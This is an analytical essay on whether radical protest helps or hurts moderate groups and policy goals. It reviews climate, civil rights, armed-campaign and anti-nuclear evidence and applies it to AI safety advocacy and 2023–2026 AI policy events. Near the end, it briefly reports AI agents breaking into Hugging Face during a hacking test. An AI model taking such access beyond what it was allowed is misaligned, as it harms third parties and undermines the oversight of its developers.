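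Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil tended to go with more support for climate policies among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth, and with less support among those who did not. This pattern was clear in comparisons between people with different levels of awareness, but weaker, and possibly due to chance, in changes over the two weeks.

In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (2026), Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues found a similar split in Germany. They collected 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments about two groups: Fridays for Future, known for authorized marches, and Last Generation, which blocked roads without warning. A language model rated how favorable each text was to Fridays for Future, and the researchers checked a sample of its ratings against human ones. On left-leaning news sites, ten extra articles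 about Last Generation in the past month were associated with 7% higher odds of a more favorable comment about Fridays for Future, while on right-leaning sites they were associated with 5% lower odds.

These effects did not last. In the longer run, commenters on left-leaning sites warmed to Fridays for Future about half as fast with coverage of Last Generation as with coverage of Fridays for Future itself. People who comment on news sites are not typical readers, and many other things changed during those years. Still, the split by political side differs from what Simpson and colleagues found, which was that party made no difference to the contrast effect. In their experiments, no newspaper or politician was telling participants what to think of the protesters.

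Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* reports that disruptive animal rights protests may harm people's attitudes to animals in the short term, but it cites later research by the group suggesting that the backlash doesn't last. A survey taken the week after a blockade may therefore overstate both the damage and the benefit.

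### Support for whom, or for what

Much of the disagreement between these studies disappears once support for the radical group, for moderate groups and for the policy are kept apart.

| Study | Radical group | Moderate group | Policy or cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Less support in 6 of 6 experiments | Not tested | Less support in 5 of 6 |
| Simpson and colleagues | Less support | Slightly more support | No clear change |
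| Dasch and colleagues | Less support | More in Britain, no clear change in the US | Not tested |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Less support | No clear change | Less support |
| Ostarek and colleagues | Not tested | Slightly more support | No clear change |

The radical group lost support in every experiment that measured this, and that is the safest prediction for a new protest. Moderate groups gained support in most of the tests, but usually only a little.

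The evidence is most divided on whether extreme protest reduces support for policy, which matters most to a movement seeking laws. Two other research teams found no clear evidence that it does. Joly, a researcher at the Free University of Berlin, varied descriptions of climate activists obstructing the public and found that people disliked the tactic but did not become significantly less supportive of the activists' goals. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 people in Britain. Participants thought worse of activists who blockaded and spray-painted property than of those who held placards, but there was no evidence that they turned against the climate movement or climate action.

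The findings may disagree because Simpson and colleagues introduced every participant to a moderate group, which gave people a respectable way to keep supporting the cause. But the preprint also asked about a moderate group, and policy support still fell. Another possible reason is that climate change is familiar enough for many people to have settled views on it. Either way, a finding of "no clear change" does not rule out harm, since a loss of a point or two can go undetected in a survey of this size and still matter in a close vote.

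A protest can also leave opinion of a policy unchanged because people don't connect the two. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) reports a survey of 250 people in July 2023, when the group was most famous. Of these, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could accurately state its demand, an end to new oil and gas licenses. Most of the others didn't know that the demand was about new production rather than stopping all fossil fuel use at once. In a separate survey, only 16% of the public had a favorable view of the group.

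### What carries over to AI

In the AI experiment closest to this question, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI's economic effects to find out why AI has not become a strongly polarizing issue. They did not study protest, so any forecast for AI protest has to rely on evidence from protests for other causes.

The finding that radical protest increases support for moderate groups is the hardest to apply to AI safety. The effect depends on people comparing radicals with moderates, and in the experiments the researchers told participants about the moderate group. When Just Stop Oil staged its blockade, half the British public already supported Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. But few voters could name any AI safety organization. Most may first hear of the cause through a blockade of a laboratory, and they would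 have no moderate group to compare with the blockaders. Social Change Lab itself suggests that the effect may be strongest in large movements where people can easily tell radicals from moderates.

The best-known AI safety groups with moderate tactics, such as PauseAI, often make radical demands. The moderate groups in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues had mild tactics and mild demands, so the results don't show whether a lawful group with a drastic demand would benefit from another group's blockade. A group that wants testing and disclosure laws is more like the moderate groups in the experiments, provided that people know it exists.

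The harm to radicals should carry over more easily, because it appeared across so many causes. Experiments may even predict reactions to AI protest better than reactions to climate protest. Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest that experiments with invented groups measure people's first reaction, when annoyance is strongest, while field studies measure the reactions of people who have seen such protests for years. Most people have never seen an AI protest, so their reactions should be closer to those in the experiments. If such protests became routine, the public might get used to them, as it may have done with climate protests.

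People may also group protesters differently than protesters group themselves. Simpson and colleagues note that the public draws vague boundaries between movements, and that flank effects might reach neighboring ones. An AI safety group could therefore lose support because of acts by data center opponents it has never met, or gain support by comparison with them. Which happens probably depends on whether the group is visible enough for people to compare the two.

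Some AI safety advocates are researchers in the field, an advantage most protest movements lack. *Out of the labs and into the streets*, a 2025 experiment on protesting scientists, cites earlier work by Friedman in which people saw a higher risk when a scientist engaged in civil disobedience. An AI researcher who accepts arrest may convince people that the danger is real, because the researcher knows the field and is making a personal sacrifice. But people who see a higher risk don't necessarily support a law to address it.

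### Questions to ask about a proposed protest

Someone judging a protest in advance can ask:

- Will people see the act as harming bystanders, and will the target seem to deserve it?
- Which moderate group will the news coverage mention, and has the public heard of it?
- Will someone who sees ten seconds of footage know what the protesters want?
- Does the plan depend on winning over recruits, who are sensitive to violence, or on getting opponents to accept a concession?

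After a protest, surveys can track changes in opinion of the protesters, a named moderate group and a specific policy, with a separate question for each. If the protest discredited the cause, support for the moderate group and the policy would fall. The protesters' own popularity is expected to fall, so a drop there proves little. If the protest had a positive flank effect, support for the moderate group would rise among people who had heard of the protest, compared with similar people who hadn't. It helps to survey the same people again after a few months, and to have them say in their own words what the protesters wanted.

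The survey also needs about 800 people in each of the two groups being compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found. An organizer who sees no change in a poll of 300 people can rule out only a huge effect.

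## What radical wings did for earlier movements

Survey answers are only indirect evidence of what changes laws and elections, so people who defend radical wings often argue from history. They point out that the American civil rights movement had Malcolm X and the Black Panthers as well as Martin Luther King, and that it won. Scholars have tried to estimate how much radicals contributed to such victories. Their answers depend heavily on which outcome they measured, from donations to the fall of governments.

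### Donations to civil rights groups

The best-known evidence for a positive radical flank effect comes from financial records. In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, Haines compiled figures on the money seven civil rights organizations received from outside sources such as churches, unions, foundations and government. He ranked the organizations from most moderate (the National Urban League) to most radical (the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, or SNCC). If radicals had provoked a white backlash against the whole movement, the moderates' outside income should have fallen.

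According to Morgan, the outside income of moderate civil rights groups generally grew from 1957 on, and the movement's total income increased dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965, income generally fell for the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) and for the next most radical group, the Congress of Racial Equality. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' funding.

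The income records are poor, with 46% of the figures estimated or missing. In an endorsement on the publisher's page for Haines's book, J. Craig Jenkins of Ohio State University says Haines showed a net benefit from radicalism "beyond a doubt". That claim is too strong for data with so many gaps.

Peaceful protest could also explain the increase, since people who have just started to care about a problem tend to give money to it. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020), a study of Black-led protest in the 1960s, cites polls in which the share of Americans naming civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963. Some donors may also have moved their money from SNCC to the NAACP, which could explain part of the NAACP's gains but not the rise in the movement's total funding. And because Haines counted government money, part of the growth may have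 come from the federal antipoverty programs that began in 1964.

Haines made a similar argument about legislation. The Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and two social spending laws of those years met long-standing demands of the moderates, and Congress passed them during a racial crisis. According to Morgan, Haines credited their passage to the threat from groups such as the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers. But the Panthers formed in October 1966, after all four laws had passed. The Black Muslims were active earlier, so the argument could still hold for them.

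More money does not always help a movement. *The Price of Civil Rights* (Francis, 2019) examines how white funders influenced the NAACP's early campaign against lynching, and uses the term "movement capture" for the way funders can shape a movement's agenda. A moderate AI safety group that gained a large donor because of other activists' blockade might find that the donor wanted a milder agenda.

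### Votes and headlines

Donors are a small and unusual part of the public. Wasow studied voters, comparing counties within 100 miles of a protest in the two years before a presidential election with other counties. He followed the same counties through the elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972, which removes the effect of county traits that didn't change. He also ran the analysis on counties that were at least 90% white to see how white voters in particular voted.

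Nearby peaceful protests raised the Democratic share of the vote by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points, while in the mostly white counties, nearby violent protests lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. Wasow treats the Democratic vote as a rough measure of support for Black interests because the Democrats were by then the party of civil rights.

He thinks news coverage explains the difference. Using about 275,000 front-page headlines, he tested whether a day's protests helped predict the next day's news better than earlier news alone did. Peaceful protests predicted headlines and speeches in Congress about civil rights, while violent ones predicted more about riots. Newspapers still tended to write about rights when police attacked peaceful protesters, but if protesters used violence, the stories turned to disorder whatever the police did.

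The New York Times ran more and longer articles about violent protests and put them closer to the front page, which fits the activist's dilemma. But violent protest did not reliably predict the public's concern about crime and disorder a month later, which weakens one step in Wasow's argument. The two moved closely together, and he suspects that monthly polling data were too coarse to show which came first.

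### What rain can prove

Rising racial tension in a city might lead to both a riot and a swing to the Republicans, even if the riot changed nobody's vote. To isolate the effect of riots, Wasow used the weather in the week after King's assassination on April 4, 1968. People riot less in the rain, and rain doesn't depend on politics. If counties that had rain that week had fewer riots nearby and also swung less to Richard Nixon, the Republican candidate, then riots probably caused some of the swing.

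The calculation divides the difference in the vote between wet and dry counties by the difference in their chances of being near a riot. Suppose rain made a county 20 percentage points less likely to be near a riot, and Hubert Humphrey, the Democratic candidate, did 1.2 points better in wet counties than in dry ones. The riots would then have lowered Humphrey's vote by 1.2 / 0.2 = 6 points in the counties near them. Wasow's actual estimates were 5.6 and 7.9 points. As a check, he repeated the analysis with rain from before the assassination and from later in April, when there were few riots. Rain in those periods had no clear relationship with the vote.

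The method works only if rain affected the vote solely by preventing riots. If 0.4 of the 1.2 points in the example came about some other way, the riots' true effect would be 4 points, so even a small effect by another route produces a large error. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies and found that social scientists have used weather to stand in for many different causes. If weather affects all of them, it can rarely affect an outcome through only one. Wasow's checks make it unlikely that permanent differences between wet and dry places explain the result, but they can't rule out other effects of rain that week, such as keeping people away from peaceful vigils.

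Weather also covers whole regions at once, so nearby places are not independent observations. *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, argues that the 2,758 observations in a different study of rain and rallies were worth only five or ten independent ones. Estimates based on one week of rain in 1968 have the same problem.

The size of the rainfall estimates is a further reason for caution. They are three to five times as large as the loss of 1.6 to 1.8 points that Wasow found when he compared counties near the April riots with similar counties elsewhere, without using rain. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (2023), which replicated more than 60 studies that used this type of method, found that such estimates often have to be at least three times larger than ordinary ones to be as statistically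 significant. Estimates that reach significance therefore tend to be too high. The smaller figures are a better guide to the size of the effect, although they do less to rule out the original worry about tense cities.

Wasow's best-known claim, that the riots tipped the 1968 election, comes from simulations that don't depend on the rainfall estimates. He simulated the election 10,000 times, giving Humphrey back about 2 points in the affected counties, and Humphrey won about 75% of the time. But the election was so close that other things could have decided it too. Steven Sprick Schuster and Anna Collins estimate that Nixon would have lost his Electoral College majority without his advantage in newspaper endorsements. The Week's *Moderate liberals' weak case against riots*, a response to an earlier draft of Wasow's paper, notes that an effect of this size wouldn't have mattered in 1972, when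 Nixon won by 23 points.

The split between the effects of peaceful and violent protest also does not hold everywhere. *Civil Rights Protests and Election Outcomes* (Karbownik, Rees and Steffens 2023) found that the peaceful protests the Poor People's Campaign held in 1968, as its bus caravans traveled to Washington, reduced both turnout and the Democratic vote in the South. *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (Enos, Kaufman and Sands 2019) found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot moved local voters toward the liberal side on some education ballot measures. Ryan Enos has warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying the 1968 results to the present, because racial politics have changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones. Wasow says that his results come from a period with more than 750 violent protests, and that a few violent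 protests might have had a different effect or none.

Haines and Wasow could both be right. White foundations may have given more to the NAACP in the same years that white voters in Ohio and New Jersey shifted to Nixon. For a movement that needs laws, voters probably matter more than foundations.

### Armed groups beside peaceful campaigns

Chenoweth and Schock asked whether armed groups help peaceful mass campaigns win. They studied 106 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government, end an occupation or secede. A campaign counted as a success only if it achieved its whole aim within a year of its peak and the outcome would probably not have happened without it.

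| Armed group | Campaigns | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 60% |
| Any | 48 | 46% |
| Grew out of the campaign | 29 | 41% |
| Separate from the campaign | 19 | 53% |

The 14-point gap between campaigns with and without an armed group could be due to chance. Chenoweth and Schock ran ten models to account for things like the level of democracy, and the estimated effect was negative in all of them but never statistically significant. They stress that their sample is small, so the results can't rule out moderate harm, but the results do make a large general benefit unlikely.

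The indirect effect, through participation, is clearer. After adjusting for population, campaigns with an armed group nearby had about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for the others. Larger campaigns succeeded more often, and combining these two estimates suggests that the lost participation cut the chance of success by very roughly 5 to 10 percentage points. When Chenoweth and Schock compared campaigns of similar size, the gap in success shrank to 2 or 3 points, as one would expect if armed groups do most of their damage by reducing participation.

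But they acknowledge that causation could run the other way, since a campaign that attracts few people may produce an armed wing out of frustration. They therefore examined four cases in which the armed group came first or appeared when participation was at its peak.

In South Africa, a civil disobedience campaign in 1952 raised African National Congress (ANC) membership from about 7,000 to 100,000. Riots that October and November gave the government a pretext for harsher laws. After police killed 69 people at Sharpeville in 1960 and the government outlawed the ANC, its leaders took up sabotage and guerrilla training, partly because they feared that more militant groups would overtake them. By 1964 the state had destroyed the armed wing, and civil resistance had stopped.

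In the 1980s the ANC's armed wing had a weakly positive effect on the anti-apartheid movement. It was small by then and mostly attacked buildings rather than white civilians. A broad coalition ran strikes and boycotts that did far more to make South Africa ungovernable. White students, churches and foreign supporters could back the coalition as an alternative to the guerrillas.

The Philippines had a similar contrast in 1986, when the United States dropped the dictator Ferdinand Marcos for a democratic opposition that it preferred to communist insurgents. But Marcos had used the insurgents to justify repression, which roughly canceled out the benefit. In Burma in 1988 the generals used the same justification, and no foreign government changed sides. Widespread repression was the only one of the eight mechanisms that Chenoweth and Schock found in all four cases. Repression is also a familiar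 response in democracies, where sabotage by animal rights and environmental activists led to new laws and prosecutions.

### The fall in nuclear orders

Unlike these movements, the American campaign against nuclear power was trying to stop a technology. Haines lists it among the movements in which earlier scholars had noticed something like a radical flank effect. Its moderates filed lawsuits and argued at licensing hearings, while its radicals occupied building sites. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people after a group called the Clamshell Alliance occupied the site of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. Two years later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities ordered no new reactors from 1979 through the end of the century.

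Reactor orders fell from about 40 in 1973 to four in 1975, before the Clamshell Alliance existed, so its occupations did not start the decline. Electricity demand was growing more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, while interest rates and construction costs were rising.

The causes are also hard to separate because they affected each other. Lawsuits and hearings delayed construction, and every month of delay added interest. The accident led regulators to demand expensive changes, and it made protesters' warnings more believable. At Seabrook, the owners canceled one of the two planned reactors as costs grew, the main owner went bankrupt in 1988, and the other reactor opened in 1990. One could argue that protest made the plant unaffordable, or that it would have been unaffordable anyway.

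In France, a large protest at the Creys-Malville reactor site in 1977 ended with a demonstrator's death. The French state, which owned the electric utility and wanted energy independence, kept building reactors, and nuclear power eventually supplied about three quarters of the country's electricity. This suggests that American protesters benefited from facing private utilities that were already losing money.

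### Selection in movement history

People who argue from history usually pick movements that won, because those are the ones they have heard of. Suppose 100 movements have radical wings and 30 succeed. If people remember 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures, they remember 27 successes and 14 failures. Movements with radical wings would then appear to succeed about two thirds of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

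One remedy is to sample movements without regard to fame. According to Chenoweth and Schock, the sociologist William Gamson drew a random sample of 53 American challenging groups from 1800 to 1945 and found that less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when a more militant one shared their cause. Wasow notes that Gamson also found that groups which used violence succeeded more often, though possibly only where the public already sympathized with them, but this doesn't show that they helped moderate groups.

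Timing also makes the effect of radical wings hard to judge, because they often appear when moderates have stalled, as the ANC's did. If the cause is losing for other reasons, the radicals will look as though they caused the defeat. But a movement that turns radical at its lowest point may recover simply because low points don't last, and the radicals will then get credit for the recovery. We therefore learn very little about a radical wing's effect from the fact that it appeared before a victory or a defeat.

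### How AI differs

Wasow's theory is about a stigmatized minority trying to win over a majority, and the AI safety cause is not in that position. It also lacks the kind of pictures that helped the civil rights movement, whose leaders chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the police there to attack peaceful marchers on camera. Most of the harm that AI safety advocates fear is in the future, so protesters can warn about it but can't show it happening. The anti-nuclear movement had the same difficulty until Three Mile Island.

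Advanced AI also comes from a small number of developers, who are easy to single out but can guard a few sites well and move training elsewhere. A utility can't easily move a power plant that serves a particular region, so opponents could fight reactors one at a time. Governments also want AI for economic and military reasons, which makes France a more worrying precedent than the United States. In the Philippines, moderates gained from radicals because a powerful government preferred the moderates' goal. A government that wants faster AI development may find a moderate pause almost as unwelcome as a radical one.

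These cases suggest three questions to ask before citing a precedent for a radical AI protest. Had the moderates' fortunes begun to change before the radicals acted? How did any similar movement without a radical wing do? Did the target have other reasons to give in?

After a protest, donation records can show whether moderate AI safety groups are gaining new donors or only taking them from the radicals. Headlines can show whether reporters are writing about AI risk or about crime. Attendance at lawful events is the most direct sign of the harm that Chenoweth and Schock describe, but researchers have to compare it with the trend before the protest, since a movement that was already shrinking may have been more likely to turn radical.

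## Whether radical demands changed what governments consider on AI

Older movements are a loose guide to AI, but AI campaigns now have several years of results. At a White House briefing in March 2023, reporters laughed at the idea that AI might kill everyone. Since then, several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, American states have passed laws that apply to the largest developers, and the head of a leading AI company has called for the industry to control its pace. People who made radical demands in those years can claim some of the credit, but officials had many other reasons to worry about AI.

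### What each demand asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) made the mildest of the four main demands. It called for a six-month halt that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the AI laboratories didn't agree quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. Alongside the radical demand for a pause, the letter asked governments for mostly ordinary regulation, such as a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits, and liability for harm that AI causes.

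More than 1,100 people had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause by the time Fortune (2023) covered it, and 27,565 had signed by May 5. They included Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Emad Mostaque, who ran an AI company. The count is only a rough measure of support for a pause. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organizers accept that some signatories disagreed with parts of the letter and say that people maliciously added false names before the launch.

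Eliezer Yudkowsky didn't sign, although Nate Soares, who ran the institute where Yudkowsky works, did. Yudkowsky explained why in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which appeared in Time magazine on March 29. He thought a six-month pause was better than nothing but far too short, because making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the largest computing clusters, track every sale of the chips that AI developers rely on, and cap the computing power for any training run, lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

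The passage on airstrikes drew the most attention. Yudkowsky wrote that governments should fear a broken moratorium more than a war between nations, and that nuclear-armed allies would have to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. His example of a target was a data center in a country outside the agreement, so his proposal went beyond penalties for members that cheat.

Readers argued about this under an Effective Altruism Forum post excerpting *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. One thought a country that violated the ban on biological weapons could also expect retaliation, even if it had never signed. Another pointed out that Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. A third replied that a strike on China would be different because China has nuclear weapons and Iraq and Syria did not.

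In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for a worldwide halt. Researchers at their institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had set out the policy side a few months earlier in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They compare four possible futures. In one, called "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere and then use it. In the other three, one country seeks control over all AI development, governments regulate as lightly as they do today, or rivals hold each other back by sabotage. The researchers consider the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in all three. Their short-run requests to American national security officials are fairly modest. They ask officials to answer some research questions, develop the capacity to stop dangerous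 AI activities, and prepare for international agreements.

The Future of Life Institute followed in October 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its central demand is a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). It includes no enforcement measures, which makes it much easier to sign than a call for airstrikes. The signatories included Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

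### How officials and the press reacted

The two demands of March 2023 reached the White House within a day of the Time article. In the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), a reporter first asked whether the administration would regulate AI as the pause letter's signatories wanted. Jean-Pierre pointed to a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the administration had released in October 2022, and to a "comprehensive process" already under way.

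The reporter then quoted a MIRI expert's warning that everyone on Earth would die. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identifies the expert as Yudkowsky. People in the room laughed, including Jean-Pierre. She said the administration was taking the matter very seriously, mentioned the comprehensive process again, and thanked the reporter for the drama. The next person to speak apologized for turning to a more serious topic.

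Both sides can cite this exchange. A claim that had circulated among specialists for years reached the president's spokeswoman in a day, and she had to answer it, but it reached her as a joke. She gave the same policy answer to the letter and to the extinction warning, so the warning doesn't seem to have gained or lost standing with the administration that afternoon.

Some of the press treated the article as a call for nuclear war. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, was harsher than the article itself, which ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a nuclear exchange and asked states to run some risk of one. Yudkowsky later denied that he had proposed using nuclear weapons first. But his wording was easy to report this way, and when a demand includes military force, press coverage is likely to focus on that part.

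*The aliens have landed, and we created them*, a 2023 BusinessWorld column, compared the letter's call for a six-month pause with Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite one and noted that his went much further. Defenders of radical demands hope for this comparison because it makes a six-month pause look cautious. The column doesn't show whether readers thought better of the letter as a result.

People who shared Yudkowsky's fears were also divided. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum expected the article to fail and to make the cause less credible to people who wanted to use AI for good. Another wondered whether breaking the Overton window might be worth the backlash. A third showed the article to four friends outside the field. One found it overwrought but still thought that AI needed safeguards, which is consistent with the article either helping or harming the cause.

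The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, raised a more conventional objection to the 2025 statement, warning that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel and colleagues).

### What changed afterward

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no specific policy demands, which helps explain why the leaders of competing companies could all sign.

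Governments then moved quickly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to share safety test results with the federal government. The following month, at a summit in Bletchley Park, England, 28 countries signed a declaration expressing concern about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute that month, and the United States created a similar body. By the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of such institutes.

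Roussel and colleagues argue that the experts' warnings triggered this political action, and that a fringe concern became a mainstream priority in under three years. In their model of two competing states, a moratorium becomes rational once the states believe that losing control of AI would be harmful enough. Roussel and colleagues think warnings matter because they strengthen that belief.

There are reasons to discount this account. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, and their paper has not yet been peer-reviewed. They infer the cause mainly from the order of events, but Jean-Pierre's answers show that the White House was already working on AI policy before the pause letter appeared. Their account of steady progress also leaves out that Trump rescinded the Biden order.

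American states kept passing AI laws after that. California passed SB 53, which requires transparency from AI developers, and New York passed the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a Mondaq report of April 2026. The 2025 demands came too late to have caused either law. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, and California's finished with SB 53 in mid-September, a few days before the book came out and a month before the superintelligence statement. Neither law limits training, and both followed the veto of a stricter California bill, SB 1047. The 2023 demands could have helped these laws indirectly.

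The clearest shift in 2026 was among company leaders. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and on September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". ANI reported that Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, while Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported. Trump rejected guardrails, according to Axios, but later signed a voluntary accord with several companies.

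How much of a change of mind these replies show depends on what each person had said before. Musk had already signed the pause letter in 2023. OpenAI had written before the letter that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased computing power. The letter quoted that sentence and replied that the time had come. Altman therefore changed his position only on timing, since his company had already accepted the principle.

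### Other things that alarmed officials

Altman's worries are older than either demand. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2014, Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon. We can't credit the Time article for their signatures on later warnings, but Yudkowsky had been trying to persuade people in the industry for about twenty years when it appeared. Comparing the dates of demands from 2023 onward would not reveal such a slow influence.

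The table sets the demands against the other events that might have caused the same shift.

| Period | Demand | Other possible causes | What officials or companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to May 2023 | Pause letter, Time article | GPT-4 came out about two weeks earlier | Company heads signed the extinction statement |
| October 2023 to May 2024 | No new one of the four | Wide use of chatbots | Biden's order, two summits, testing institutes |
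| 2025 | Book, superintelligence statement | Fear for jobs, fights over data centers | Trump rescinded the order; two states passed laws |
| April 2026 | No new one of the four | Anthropic's Mythos model | Senior American officials questioned company heads |
| July to September 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents | OpenAI paused some training; Amodei's essay |

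The effect of the 2023 demands on governments is almost impossible to separate from the effect of that year's jump in AI capabilities. The signatories of the pause letter defined the systems they wanted to stop by comparison with GPT-4, so without that model there would have been no such letter. Officials could also try GPT-4 for themselves.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in decades-old software, and said it was too dangerous for public release. Platformer cites reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had questioned technology executives about the security of AI models before the release, and that British financial regulators were hurrying to assess the risks. The Trump administration had shown little interest in the AI safety cause, but Mythos got its attention within days, which none of the radical demands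 is known to have done.

An even more alarming incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents took part. Axios reported that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. No leading developer had announced a pause in response to the 2023 open letter calling for one, which tens of thousands of people signed. Amodei's essay came about two months after the break-in and eleven months after the superintelligence statement, which also suggests that the break-in mattered more than the statement.

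Jobs and data centers probably explain more of the public's anger. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) reports that local resistance blocked or delayed 20 proposed data center projects, worth $98 billion, between April and June 2025. People complained about electricity bills, water use, and dust and light from construction. New York has since considered a three-year moratorium on new data center permits, and in April 2026 Maine looked set to become the first state to temporarily ban building them.

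These proposals look a lot like Yudkowsky's demand to shut down large computing clusters, but they may not be a success for AI safety advocates, because their supporters mostly want to protect their towns. A ban in Maine would do nothing about a data center in Texas. If the residents' complaints about electricity and water were resolved, much of the support for a moratorium might disappear.

Research on other AI disputes supports this. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases in which people challenged AI developers, users or regulators, such as the British students who forced the government to drop a grading algorithm. Success depended partly on coalitions, public attention, and whether the harm was tangible and traceable to someone. Wins were often partial or reversible. Extinction is a much less tangible harm because it hasn't happened,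 so campaigns about it may be harder to win. But the study covered well-documented cases and left out manifestos, so we can't use it to estimate how often campaigns that rely only on argument succeed.

### What polls say about pausing and regulating AI

If radical demands moved the Overton window as its inventor described, they did so by persuading voters. The polls below are from YouGov, Reuters/Ipsos, the Future of Life Institute, NBC News and Gallup, as reported by Roussel and colleagues, by Nolan, and by Kestin and Soares (2026) in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

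| Date | People asked | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov, Americans | Concern that AI will cause human extinction | 43% at least somewhat concerned |
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos, Americans | Whether AI threatens humanity's future | 61% yes |
| July 2023 | YouGov, 1,001 American voters | Whether extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | 70% agreed |
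| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute, Americans | No superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable | 64% agreed |
| March 2026 | NBC News, American voters | General view of AI | 26% positive, 46% negative |
| April 2026 | Gallup, Generation Z | Feelings about AI | 31% angry, up from 22% a year earlier |

Roussel and colleagues also report that about 60% of people supported the six-month pause, but they don't date the figure, and they cite a Future of Life Institute publication from October 2025 for it.

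These numbers don't establish a rising trend, because almost every pollster asked a different question. The 61% from May 2023 comes from a question about danger, and the 64% from October 2025 comes from a question about policy. Roussel and colleagues treat the Reuters/Ipsos poll as confirming the 64%, but it can't, because it is more than two years older and didn't ask about superintelligence. The group that commissioned the October 2025 poll was also campaigning for the position the 64% took. Only Gallup repeated its question, and it attributed the growing anger to fears about entry-level jobs.

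Early polls cast some doubt on the claim that radicals made concern about AI acceptable to voters. In July 2023, four months after the pause letter and the Time article, 70% of American voters agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Few voters are likely to have read either piece. Most probably found the idea reasonable as soon as a pollster described it. Yudkowsky's friends told him that people outside the industry reacted this way.

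If most voters already tolerated strong measures in 2023, the Overton window was fairly wide, and something else kept governments from adopting them. Voters may have accepted such measures without caring much about them, so politicians didn't expect to lose votes by ignoring them. Industry lobbying also mattered. According to Platformer, OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, worked to weaken the European Union's AI Act, and sent a sheriff with a subpoena to the home of an advocate for SB 53. Platformer also cites a survey from early 2026 in which AI was rising in importance to voters faster than any other issue. Radical demands could contribute to that rise by keeping AI in the news, but so could layoffs or a new data center nearby.

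### Whether extreme arguments persuade

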